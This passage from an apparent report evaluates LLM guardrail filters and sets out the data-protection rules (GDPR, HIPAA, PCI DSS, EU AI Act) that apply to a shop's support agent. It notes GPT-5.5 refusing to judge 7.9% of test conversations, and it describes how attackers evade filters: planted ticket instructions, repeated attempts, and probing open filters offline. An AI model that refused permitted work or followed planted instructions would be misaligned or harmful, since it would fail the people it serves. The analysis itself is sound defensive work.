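Sentinel did well on emails but missed almost every attack in a table, which shows why a company has to test each format separately. PIGuard was the most consistent of the detectors, but it stopped a quarter of harmless prompts, so it would be hard to use for blocking. The test included no harmless emails, so the rate for those might be lower or higher. Mozilla.ai takes a more favorable view, concluding that PIGuard performed admirably and was permissive enough to let harmless prompts through.

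Mozilla.ai also tested whether two general-purpose judge models could detect faulty tool calls, such as those with missing inputs or the wrong tool. GLIDER detected 32% of them and FlowJudge 4%. FlowJudge improved to 52% when its instructions included examples, but its verdicts varied between runs, with chance-corrected agreement of only about 0.26, where 1 is perfect. It scored one correct call 1, then 2, then 1 again, with a different reason each time. Neither model was made for this task, and Mozilla.ai notes that newer guard models show progress on it.

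### Specialist fields

A request can be harmful in a way that only a specialist, such as a banker or a doctor, would notice. Choi and colleagues built a test of 2,275 items from finance, medicine and law to measure this. The table gives F1 scores.

| Filter | Users' requests | AI systems' answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Azure's content-safety service | 14.1% | 2.6% |
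| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1% | 84.2% |
| WildGuard | 84.4% | 77.4% |
| ExpGuard | 93.3% | 92.7% |

The moderation services in the first two rows screen for categories such as hate and violence, and a polite question about hiding an investment loss fits none of them. Their scores therefore don't mean that they fail at their intended task, but they would be a poor choice for a bank that wants to catch financial misconduct.

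ExpGuard had the advantage of training on examples made by the same process as the test. When the team trained it without the specialist examples, its score on requests fell to 85.3%, about the same as WildGuard's. Its score on answers fell by less than a point, to 92.0%, so most of its lead there must come from something else. The other guard models in the comparison date from 2024 or earlier, and the test is only in English.

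The labels also have limits. Bank employees on the team checked the financial items, but nobody with medical or legal expertise checked the rest. One item labelled harmful asks how to carry out arbitrage betting, which means placing bets with several bookmakers so that one of them always pays. The team itself notes that this isn't always illegal. A high score on this test doesn't establish whether a bank should answer such a question, block it, or send it to a person.

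When Choi and colleagues disguised the harmful requests with known evasion methods, some guard models caught more of them than when they were undisguised. The researchers attribute this to the models recognising the disguise but not the meaning of the original request. A company that tests a filter only with obvious attacks could therefore overestimate how well the filter handles plainly worded requests in technical language.

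### Following a company's written policy

A policy-reading model could in principle handle the shop's own rules, but the open models that Zhang and colleagues tested failed on long policies with exceptions. Each conversation in their test came with a policy of about 16 independent rules, or about 29 once they added exceptions and conditions. The model had to name exactly the rules that the conversation broke, usually five or six.

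| Model and method | Independent rules | Rules with exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% |

Checking one rule at a time raised gpt-oss-safeguard's score on the harder policies from 2.0% to 42.3%. For this test, the team also gathered the exceptions and conditions relevant to each rule, which a company would have to do when writing its own policy. The company would also need about 29 model calls per conversation instead of one.

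When rules were independent, models often matched a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the speaker was rejecting the idea. If a customer quotes an abusive message to complain about it, this mistake attributes the abuse to the customer. When rules had exceptions, models tended to apply an exception because a phrase in the conversation resembled it, even when other details ruled it out.

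GPT-5.5 also refused to judge 7.9% of the conversations in the whole-policy test, and the scores exclude these. A guardrail would still have to handle such conversations, which are likely to include the most harmful ones.

### Language and context

*Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, also from Mozilla.ai, suggests that the language a policy is written in can change how guardrails apply it. The team wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers or officials might ask, translated them into Farsi, and collected answers from three language models. Three guardrails then judged each answer twice, once with the policy in English and once with it in Farsi.

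Glider's score moved by at least 2 points on its 5-point scale in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on which model had written the answer. A guardrail built on GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, changed its verdict in 10% to 21% of cases. FlowJudge's scores hardly changed, but they may have been stable only because it gave nearly every answer a high score. The team ran Glider only once because of time and memory limits, so some of its changes may be random variation of the kind that FlowJudge showed with tool calls.

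The written explanations were also unreliable, especially with the Farsi policy. Glider criticised an answer for terms that didn't appear in it, and in another case treated the user as Syrian, although nothing in the question indicated this. A reviewer who read only the explanation couldn't detect these errors.

Some answers were dangerous for reasons a general policy wouldn't mention. Telling someone to contact their embassy is harmless for most travellers, but it could expose a political refugee to arrest. A filter can catch this only if somebody has written the risk into the policy.

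Guardrails also approved laws, deadlines and contact details that they couldn't check. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes a follow-up in which 35 conference participants compared judges with and without tools such as web search. The two kinds of judge gave the same verdict 90% of the time. Search helped in some cases, for example by exposing a factual error that the judge without tools had missed. When given search, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in every run, but GPT-5 Nano rarely did. A guardrail that searches the web may also send part of a customer's message to another company, which could defeat the purpose of running it in-house.

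### Does the request fit the agent's role?

A company can describe what its agent is for and block everything else, instead of listing every kind of harm. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, October 2026) describes how Uber does this. A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads each user message along with a list of permitted requests and answers "allow" or "block". It also checks the agent's final answer against a second list. With this system, the shop's agent would refuse to write a school essay because essays aren't on the list.

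The team tested it on 2,000 messages written for four imaginary assistants that handled office work, team chat, banking and travel. The correct result was to block 996 and allow the other 1,004.

| Instructions to the judge | Correct blocks (of 996) | False blocks (of 1,004) |
|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 747 | 37 |
| List of permitted requests | 897 | 37 |
| The same list after one revision | 949 | 36 |
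| List of prohibited requests only | 508 | 87 |
| Revised permitted list and prohibited list | 976 | 82 |

The list of permitted requests accounts for most of the improvement. The team then read the mistakes and reworded the list, which produced 52 more correct blocks and no additional false ones. The new wording might have worked only on these messages, so the team repeated the process with separate sets for revising and testing. Accuracy still rose from 92.4% to 96.0%.

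Most of the gain came from requests outside the agent's role. The general description caught 92.6% of attacks but only 57.3% of out-of-role messages, such as a sensible travel question sent to the banking assistant. The revised list caught 93.5% of these out-of-role messages. A list of prohibited requests caught only 14.5%, because nobody can list every request outside an agent's role.

These results probably overstate the system's accuracy. The team labelled the messages using the same list of permitted requests that it gave to the judge, and real customers make requests that the list doesn't clearly cover. Pal and colleagues report that, in use at Uber, the system wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate messages and wrongly allows less than 2% of those it should stop. These figures are more encouraging, but outsiders can't check them. They probably exclude prompts above the system's length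 limit, which make up 2.1% of traffic and which the software rejects without judging them.

The system inspects only the user's message and the final answer, not tool calls or their results. If an instruction hidden in an old ticket made the shop's agent send a refund to the wrong person, the system might detect something strange in the agent's reply, but only after the money had gone. The test also evaluated messages one at a time, so it provides little evidence of how the system handles an attack spread over a long conversation.

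### When few messages are harmful

Half of the messages in the Persona Guardrail test deserved blocking. In a real shop, nearly all customers want ordinary help. Suppose the agent receives 10,000 messages and 1% of them, or 100, should be blocked. At the rates for the revised list, the results would be:

- correct blocks: 100 × 949/996, or about 95
- false blocks: 9,900 × 36/1,004, or about 355

Only 95 of the 450 blocked messages should have been blocked, so the filter's precision is 21%, compared with 96% in the test. About four out of five people who see an error message have done nothing wrong. More than half of the blocks would be correct only if more than about 3.6% of messages deserved blocking.

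Lowering the false-positive rate matters far more here than raising recall by a few points. Perfect recall would add 5 correct blocks, while halving the false-positive rate would spare about 180 customers from being wrongly blocked. There would be fewer than 99 false blocks at Uber's reported rate of less than 1%, and about 2,500 at PIGuard's 26%.

False positives accumulate when an agent checks its text at every step. If the shop ran eight independent checks on each ticket, each with a false-positive rate of 3.6%, about 25% of harmless tickets would be stopped at least once. The same rate is much less of a problem if the filter only flags messages. A member of staff could read the 450 flagged messages out of 10,000 and would find nearly all of the harmful ones there.

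### One layer, or false confidence?

These filters can be useful without catching everything. Suppose the agent's own model refuses 80% of harmful requests and a filter catches 80%. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of harmful requests get past both. But a filter built on the same kind of model as the agent can share its weaknesses, in which case more than 4% will get through.

A filter also works better against someone who tries once than against someone who keeps trying. The revised Persona Guardrail missed 4.7% of the messages it should have blocked, so a single bad request will usually fail, but someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 62% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't independent, and a persistent attacker also learns from each refusal. When Pal and colleagues had other AI models attack the system over several turns, it still blocked more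 than 85% of the attacks from the strongest model, even when that model had the full list of permitted requests. But the attacking models refused to take part 17% to 71% of the time on the first turn, so a willing human might do better.

*OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025), published in Fortune after OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, reported critics' worry that companies will trust the filters too much. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the Canadian institute Mila, said that open models help attackers as well as defenders, because anyone can study them to find ways around them. An attacker can download the filter, try thousands of messages on it in private, and send the company only one that works, so the company would have no log of the failed attempts.

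Others thought the release was worth the risk. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected some short-term harm but stronger defences in the long run, because more people can find and fix weaknesses. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said that determined attackers will probably succeed anyway, but that open filters are still useful against less determined ones. His group had accidentally found a method that got past the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time.

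Trager's argument is convincing for a shop that mainly gets rude messages, off-topic requests and the occasional trick copied from a website. It is little reassurance to a company whose agent can move large sums of money, because that company attracts the determined attackers he expects to succeed. Krueger's worry applies less to a company that keeps its choice of filter and its policy private, although an attacker could try the few popular open models in turn.

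Published test results can also create false confidence, even if nobody studies the model's weights. Qwen3Guard scored 91.0% on public prompts, so a buyer who read only that result would expect about one mistake in every eleven prompts. On Young's new prompts, it made about seven in eleven. The buyer's logs would not reveal this, because a missed attack leaves no entry.

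## How do they fit into data-protection law and company data governance?

A filter that misses some personal data can still help a company comply, because data-protection law mostly requires measures that suit the risk, not perfect ones. But masking personal data rarely exempts the text from the law. Anna's ticket will usually still be personal data after a filter has removed her name, and the shop will still have its duties towards her.

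### What EU law asks of the shop

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the shop is a "controller" because it decides why and how to use Anna's data. A firm that runs a model for the shop, under its instructions, is a "processor".

Article 5 of the GDPR limits personal data to what the purpose requires, a principle known as data minimisation. Masking is one way to apply it. The payment system may need Anna's card number to find the second charge, but the model can usually write the request with a placeholder. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, takes a similar view of AI training data. Its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) list filters and pseudonymisation among the measures for minimising that data.

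Changing the tool to return less data is often better than masking its output, because a detector can miss data that should be masked. If the payment system returns Anna's address and three years of orders, the shop could have it return only the two charges.

Article 32 of the GDPR requires security that suits the risk, taking into account cost and the state of the art. Its examples include pseudonymisation, encryption and regular testing of whether the measures work. A company that installs a filter but never tests it has therefore done only part of what the article describes.

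Article 9 prohibits using "special categories" of data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The categories are health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Article 10 has separate rules for criminal convictions. If Anna mentions her chemotherapy, the shop holds health data even if it didn't want to. The shop can't rely on a filter to keep that data from the model, since Presidio found only 7% of the most sensitive items in ServiceNow's benchmark.

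One such message can make a whole archive count as special-category data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) cite a court ruling that a company must treat a mixed dataset this way if it can't process the parts separately. They also state that removing personal data is itself a use of personal data and needs a legal basis. If the filter is another firm's online service, that firm is probably another processor, and the shop would need a contract with it.

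### Pseudonymised and anonymous data

Under the GDPR, data is pseudonymised if nobody can link it to a particular person without additional information, and the company stores that information separately and protects it. Pseudonymised data is still personal data for the company that can link it back to people. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, which is data that doesn't relate to an identified or identifiable person.

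Removing a name is not enough to make data anonymous. According to the EDPB, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that they can be treated differently. In its example, a street camera shows many people in black suits and many with dogs, but only one in a black suit with a dog. That description identifies the person without a name. For data to be anonymous, the chance of identification must be insignificant in reality, though it doesn't have to be zero.

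The guidelines propose three tests, which are easy to try on Anna's masked ticket:

- **No record isolation:** the data contains no unique combination of details about one person. The shop probably has only one ticket about a kettle that it charged for twice on 3 March, so the ticket fails.
- **No linkage:** nobody can match the data to other records about the same person. Anyone with the shop's payment records could match the date and the two charges, so it probably fails here too.
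- **No inference:** nobody can use the data to learn something meaningful about a particular person. If the ticket mentions chemotherapy, a match with the payment records would reveal who is ill.

Text that passes all three tests is anonymous. If it fails one, it may still be anonymous, but the company has to investigate further, for example by checking who could actually get the payment records.

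These tests apply to every person in a dataset. If masking works for 999 customers and fails for one, the EDPB would treat the whole set as containing personal data unless the company handles the parts separately. This standard is hard for an automatic filter to meet, since even with 98% recall it will usually miss at least one item in a task with 50.

The name of Presidio's masking module, the anonymizer, can mislead because the module's output is not necessarily anonymous in law. The EDPB tells companies not to describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable. Italy fined the health-data company IQVIA 7 million euros over supposedly anonymised data, according to *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026).

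The guidelines are a draft, on which the EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026, so the final version may differ.

### What the Court decided in EDPS v SRB

Whether data is personal can depend on who holds it, which matters when a company sends masked text to an outside model. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the EU's *EDPS v SRB* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments on possible compensation. It sent some of the comments, pseudonymised, to the consulting firm Deloitte without having told the respondents that Deloitte would receive them. Some respondents complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions.

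The Court held that a personal opinion is closely linked to the person who expresses it, so the comments related to the people who wrote them. By the same reasoning, Anna's complaint relates to Anna even if it contains little information about her.

It also held that pseudonymised data is not personal data for everyone in every case, because a recipient may be unable to identify the people concerned. Deloitte would be such a recipient only if it could not reverse the pseudonymisation, including by checking the comments against other information, as the Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains.

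However, the SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte. That duty arises when the controller collects the data, so it depends on whether the controller can identify people at that time. The Court sent the case back to the lower court. The Court was applying the data-protection law for EU institutions, but the EDPB uses the same reasoning for the GDPR.

The most practical result for the shop is that its privacy notice has to cover the firm that hosts the model, even if good masking means that firm receives only placeholders.

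### Where restorable placeholders fall

A restorable placeholder such as [PERSON_1] is a form of pseudonymisation, and the table that links it to "Anna Weber" is the additional information that the shop must keep separate. Whether the masked ticket is personal data depends on who holds it:

| Holder of the masked ticket | Personal data for that holder? |
|---|---|
| The shop, with the table | Yes |
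| The shop, after deleting the table but keeping the original ticket | Yes, because it can compare the two |
| A model host acting on the shop's instructions | Yes, under the EDPB's draft |
| A recipient using the text for its own purposes | Depends on whether it could realistically identify Anna |

The third row will probably surprise companies that expected *EDPS v SRB* to help them. The EDPB says that whether a processor's data is personal should be judged from the controller's position, because otherwise a company could avoid the GDPR by outsourcing the work. In its example, which is close to Anna's case, an online retailer sends excerpts from its customer records to an agency for analysis, and the excerpts are personal data for both. So the shop needs a processor contract with the model host and, if the host is outside the EU, has to follow the rules on sending data there.

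A recipient's promise not to identify anyone doesn't settle the fourth row. The EDPB accepts contract terms as an addition to technical measures but doesn't treat them like a legal prohibition.

Reusing the same placeholder for a person also weakens the protection. In another of the EDPB's examples, several websites give an advertising company a pseudonym for each visitor instead of a name. The company can still follow each person from site to site and choose adverts for them, so the pseudonyms identify people. If the shop replaced Anna's email address with the same hash in every ticket, the recipient could build a similar history. Using new placeholders for each conversation avoids this, but the agent then can't tell that two tickets came from the same customer.

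Pseudonymisation still has legal benefits. According to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities*, draft EDPB guidelines from January 2025 describe it as helping with data-protection principles, data protection by design and security. Pseudonymising data can also help a company rely on its "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for using it. But if someone steals the shop's table along with the masked tickets, the shop may have to report a breach to the regulator and its customers.

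The rules may change. The Board was still working on the 2025 draft in February 2026, after the Court's judgment (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*). EU governments agreed their position on wider reforms on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), but they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

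### Can someone still identify the customer?

The legal tests depend partly on how easily somebody can work out who wrote a masked text. Yashwant and colleagues note that a name with a job title and employer is often enough to identify a person. Their resume filters hide the name but keep the employer, city and skills because the model needs them. Keeping those details may be safe for a warehouse worker at a large company but not for the only forklift instructor at a small one.

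*The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, October 2026) reports an experiment that used the same clinical documents to measure detection, usefulness and the risk of re-identifying patients. Maier explains that researchers usually study the three on different data, so nobody can compare the trade-offs. Fifteen detectors, including a rule engine, a German specialist model and two models that take labels at run time, marked the identifying text. Maier's team then varied how it replaced that text, and tested how much later tasks suffered and whether an attacker could identify patients.

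Maier concludes that pseudonymising clinical text has become "very safe" with a large enough group of detectors. This is encouraging for a hospital that prepares records for research and can run many detectors on each one, but it is weak support for an agent with a single filter. Running fifteen detectors at every step the agent takes would add time and produce more false positives.

In Jathanna's smaller test, a language model could guess almost none of the values behind placeholders. But guessing a missing value is different from matching a ticket to other records, which a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen customer list could do.

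Either result could become outdated. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of identifying people, and recommends that companies repeat their assessments from time to time.

### HIPAA's two routes

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health insurers, most healthcare providers and firms that handle patient data for them. It would apply to a clinic whose agent reads patient messages, but not to the kettle shop. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) describes the purpose of de-identification as legal rather than technical. Under HIPAA, for example, if a clinic de-identifies data by either of two routes, the law no longer treats the result as protected health information.

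The Safe Harbor route requires the clinic to remove 18 kinds of identifier. The table groups them and compares them with the labels in OpenAI's Privacy Filter.

| HIPAA identifiers | Closest Privacy Filter label |
|---|---|
| Names | `private_person` |
| Places smaller than a state | `private_address`, if specific and associated with a private person |
| Dates linked to the patient, except the year; ages over 89 | `private_date` for dates that identify someone; none for ages |
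| Phone numbers; fax numbers; email addresses | `private_phone`; `private_email` |
| Social security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers | `account_number`, with uncertain coverage of medical and licence numbers |
| Vehicle identifiers; device identifiers | None specific |
| Web addresses; IP addresses | `private_url` |
| Biometric identifiers; full-face photographs | None, because the model reads only text |
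| Any other unique number, characteristic or code | None |

The last row is the hardest for any filter with fixed labels, because a phrase like "the mayor's twin sister" could be a unique characteristic but contains no name or number. An admission date of 3 March must also be removed, but Privacy Filter marks only dates that identify a private person, so it may miss this one. Presidio's DATE_TIME is closer to the rule because it covers every date, although it also removes harmless ones. HIPAA lets a clinic keep the first three digits of a US postal code if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people, so applying this exception requires a population table as well as a detector.

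The rule also covers identifiers of the patient's relatives, household members and employers. Privacy Filter has no label for organisations, so an employer's name could stay in the text. Even after removing all 18 kinds of identifier, the clinic does not comply if it actually knows that the remaining information could identify the patient.

Under the other route, Expert Determination, someone with suitable statistical knowledge has to find that the risk of identification is "very small" for the expected recipient, and document the methods and results. Tests of a filter's recall could be part of that analysis but can't replace it, because recall doesn't measure how easily the remaining text could identify someone.

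HIPAA is less strict than the GDPR about placeholders that can be replaced with the original data. A clinic may assign a code for re-identifying a patient later, as long as it doesn't derive the code from the patient's information or disclose how to reverse it. An arbitrary placeholder such as [PERSON_1] can meet that condition, but a hash of the patient's email address can't. HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers doesn't include diagnoses, so text with all 18 removed can still describe a patient's illness.

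### Card numbers on screen and in storage

The card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, limits how much of a card number people can see. Under version 4, staff may see at most the first six or eight digits, which identify the issuing bank, and the last four, unless they have a legitimate business need to see more. Anna's number could appear as 4242 42** **** 4242.

Presidio's `CREDIT_CARD` label and Privacy Filter's `account_number` label can support this rule by marking the whole number. Replacing the number with a placeholder hides more than the rule requires. LangChain's option to show only the last four digits also fits the rule. But the filter has to find the number first, and Presidio found only 70% of card numbers in one set of untidy texts.

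The standard also requires a company to make stored card numbers unreadable, for example with strong encryption, so hiding digits on a screen isn't enough if the ticket database keeps the full number in readable form. The company may not keep the three- or four-digit security code after the bank has authorised the payment, even if the code is encrypted. Presidio's standard list has no type for that code, though OpenAI's Contains PII check adds one. A filter is unlikely to recognise the code if a customer writes only "it's 123", so the shop should give customers a secure payment form and ask them not to send card details in tickets.

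### Logging under the EU AI Act

The logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These generally include agents that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, but not most customer-service agents, such as those that handle refunds.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A company that builds its own recruitment agent may be both provider and deployer.

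The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval. In its November 2025 package of digital reforms, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as also amending the GDPR. A company with a high-risk agent should take its date from the current consolidated text of the Act, because older guides give only the 2024 dates.

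Neither Article 12 nor the six-month minimum requires a company to keep every message in full. A guardrail log often needs only the type of data, the action taken and the time, not another copy of the applicant's address. The Act also makes the retention period subject to data-protection law.

### The guardrail's own records

A guardrail can create the kind of file it should prevent. If the shop runs OpenAI's Contains PII check on Anna's ticket for card numbers and email addresses, the result would include these fields:

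```
"detected_entities": {
  "CREDIT_CARD": ["4242 4242 4242 4242"],
  "EMAIL_ADDRESS": ["anna.weber@example.com"]
},
"checked_text": "... My card number is <CREDIT_CARD>. ..."
```

The results list the real values by type, so a thief would find a month of logged results easier to use than the original tickets. If the check also decodes hidden data, the results include the encoded strings it found, which anyone can decode.

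Privacy Filter poses a similar risk. OpenAI's documentation shows that when a developer asks for detailed output, the command-line tool returns the original text and each value it found along with the masked version. Presidio's decision log and Amazon's invocation logs need the same care.

Yashwant and colleagues note that the data also goes to the model's provider, application logs and monitoring tools that store each prompt and answer. The company has to protect and eventually delete every copy. If it masks the text before any of these systems receive it, they all store placeholders. Masking only just before the model may leave the real values in systems that received the text earlier.

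A safer record contains the type of data, its position, the score and the action, but not the value. Hashing the value lets staff recognise a repeated card number, but someone who reads the log can recover the full number if the log also shows the first six and last four digits and the hash doesn't depend on a secret key. Only six digits of a 16-digit number are then unknown, and only 100,000 of their million combinations pass the Luhn check. A computer can hash all of those almost immediately and find the match.

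### Turning the rules into settings

Somebody at the company has to decide what happens to each kind of data before a developer can configure it. An example for the shop might look like this:

| Data | Sent to the outside model | Sent to tools | Ordinary log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's name and email address | Numbered placeholder | Restore for that customer's payment lookup and email | Type only |
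| Card number | Numbered placeholder | Restore for the payment system only | Type only |
| Card security code | Remove for good | Never | Type only |
| Health details | Stop and pass the ticket to staff | Never | "Sensitive data" |
| Another customer's details | Remove for good | Block in emails | Type and source |
| Access keys | Remove for good and alert staff | Never | Service and source, so that staff can cancel the key |
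| Internal refund limit | Allow | Block in emails to customers | Name of the rule |
| Planted instructions | Block the document | Block | Source and score |

Several rows in the table depend on information a detector doesn't have, such as whose address a message contains. The shop also needs ordinary access controls on its databases, and should give the agent only the access the current ticket requires.

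OpenAI's guide to governed agents recommends writing such policies as code, with version numbers, and distributing them to every team as a package. A company can then establish which rules were in force on a given day, but this doesn't guarantee that the rules worked. By default, OpenAI's toolkit reports a crashed check in the same way as a clean message, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that there was no personal data during an hour when the check was down. A useful audit record therefore distinguishes a check that found nothing from one that didn't run. It also includes the versions of the detector and the policy, and the point at which the check took place.

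The GDPR sets no general retention period for these records, but it doesn't allow a company to keep personal data longer than it needs to. The shop could delete the text of flagged messages a few days after review and keep the records that contain no values for longer. If Anna asks for a copy of her data or asks the shop to delete it, the shop has to consider the logs and the placeholder table as well as the ticket.

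OpenAI recommends that companies using Privacy Filter in sensitive fields such as medicine, law, finance and recruitment keep a way for people to review its results. Reviewers usually have to read the unmasked text to find what the filter missed, which gives more people access to the most sensitive messages. The company should restrict and record that access too.

### What a filter can prove

OpenAI says that Privacy Filter is not "an anonymization, compliance, or a safety guarantee". The model's eight labels may not match a company's policy or the law. It can miss some sensitive data, and it can also remove too much, including details that an auditor needs later. OpenAI considers it misuse to rely on the default settings without testing them on the company's own kind of text.

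OpenAI makes a much bolder claim in its guide to governed agents, where it says any team can "pip install instant compliance" (pip is the standard tool for installing Python software). The model card is the better one to rely on, because installing a package can apply the same checks in every project, but it can't give the shop a legal basis for using Anna's data, write its privacy notice or decide how long to keep her ticket.

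The filter can serve as evidence that the shop took reasonable measures. In December 2023, in a case about hackers who took data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a breach does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation has to prove its measures were appropriate. Records of what the shop tested, what the filter missed and what the shop changed afterwards would be much stronger evidence than a licence for a well-known filter, which would prove little. The EDPB similarly expects companies that anonymise data to document the process and its tests.

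The size of the test limits what the shop can claim. If the filter finds all of 100 card numbers taken at random from real tickets, its true miss rate could still be about 3%, because a filter with that miss rate has about a 5% chance of finding all 100. With 300 numbers and no misses, the upper limit falls to about 1%. To show 99.9% recall, which would usually be enough to catch all 50 items in a task, the shop would need to test about 3,000 numbers with no misses. It would also need separate tests for names, addresses and each language its customers use, because a good result for card numbers is no evidence about the others.
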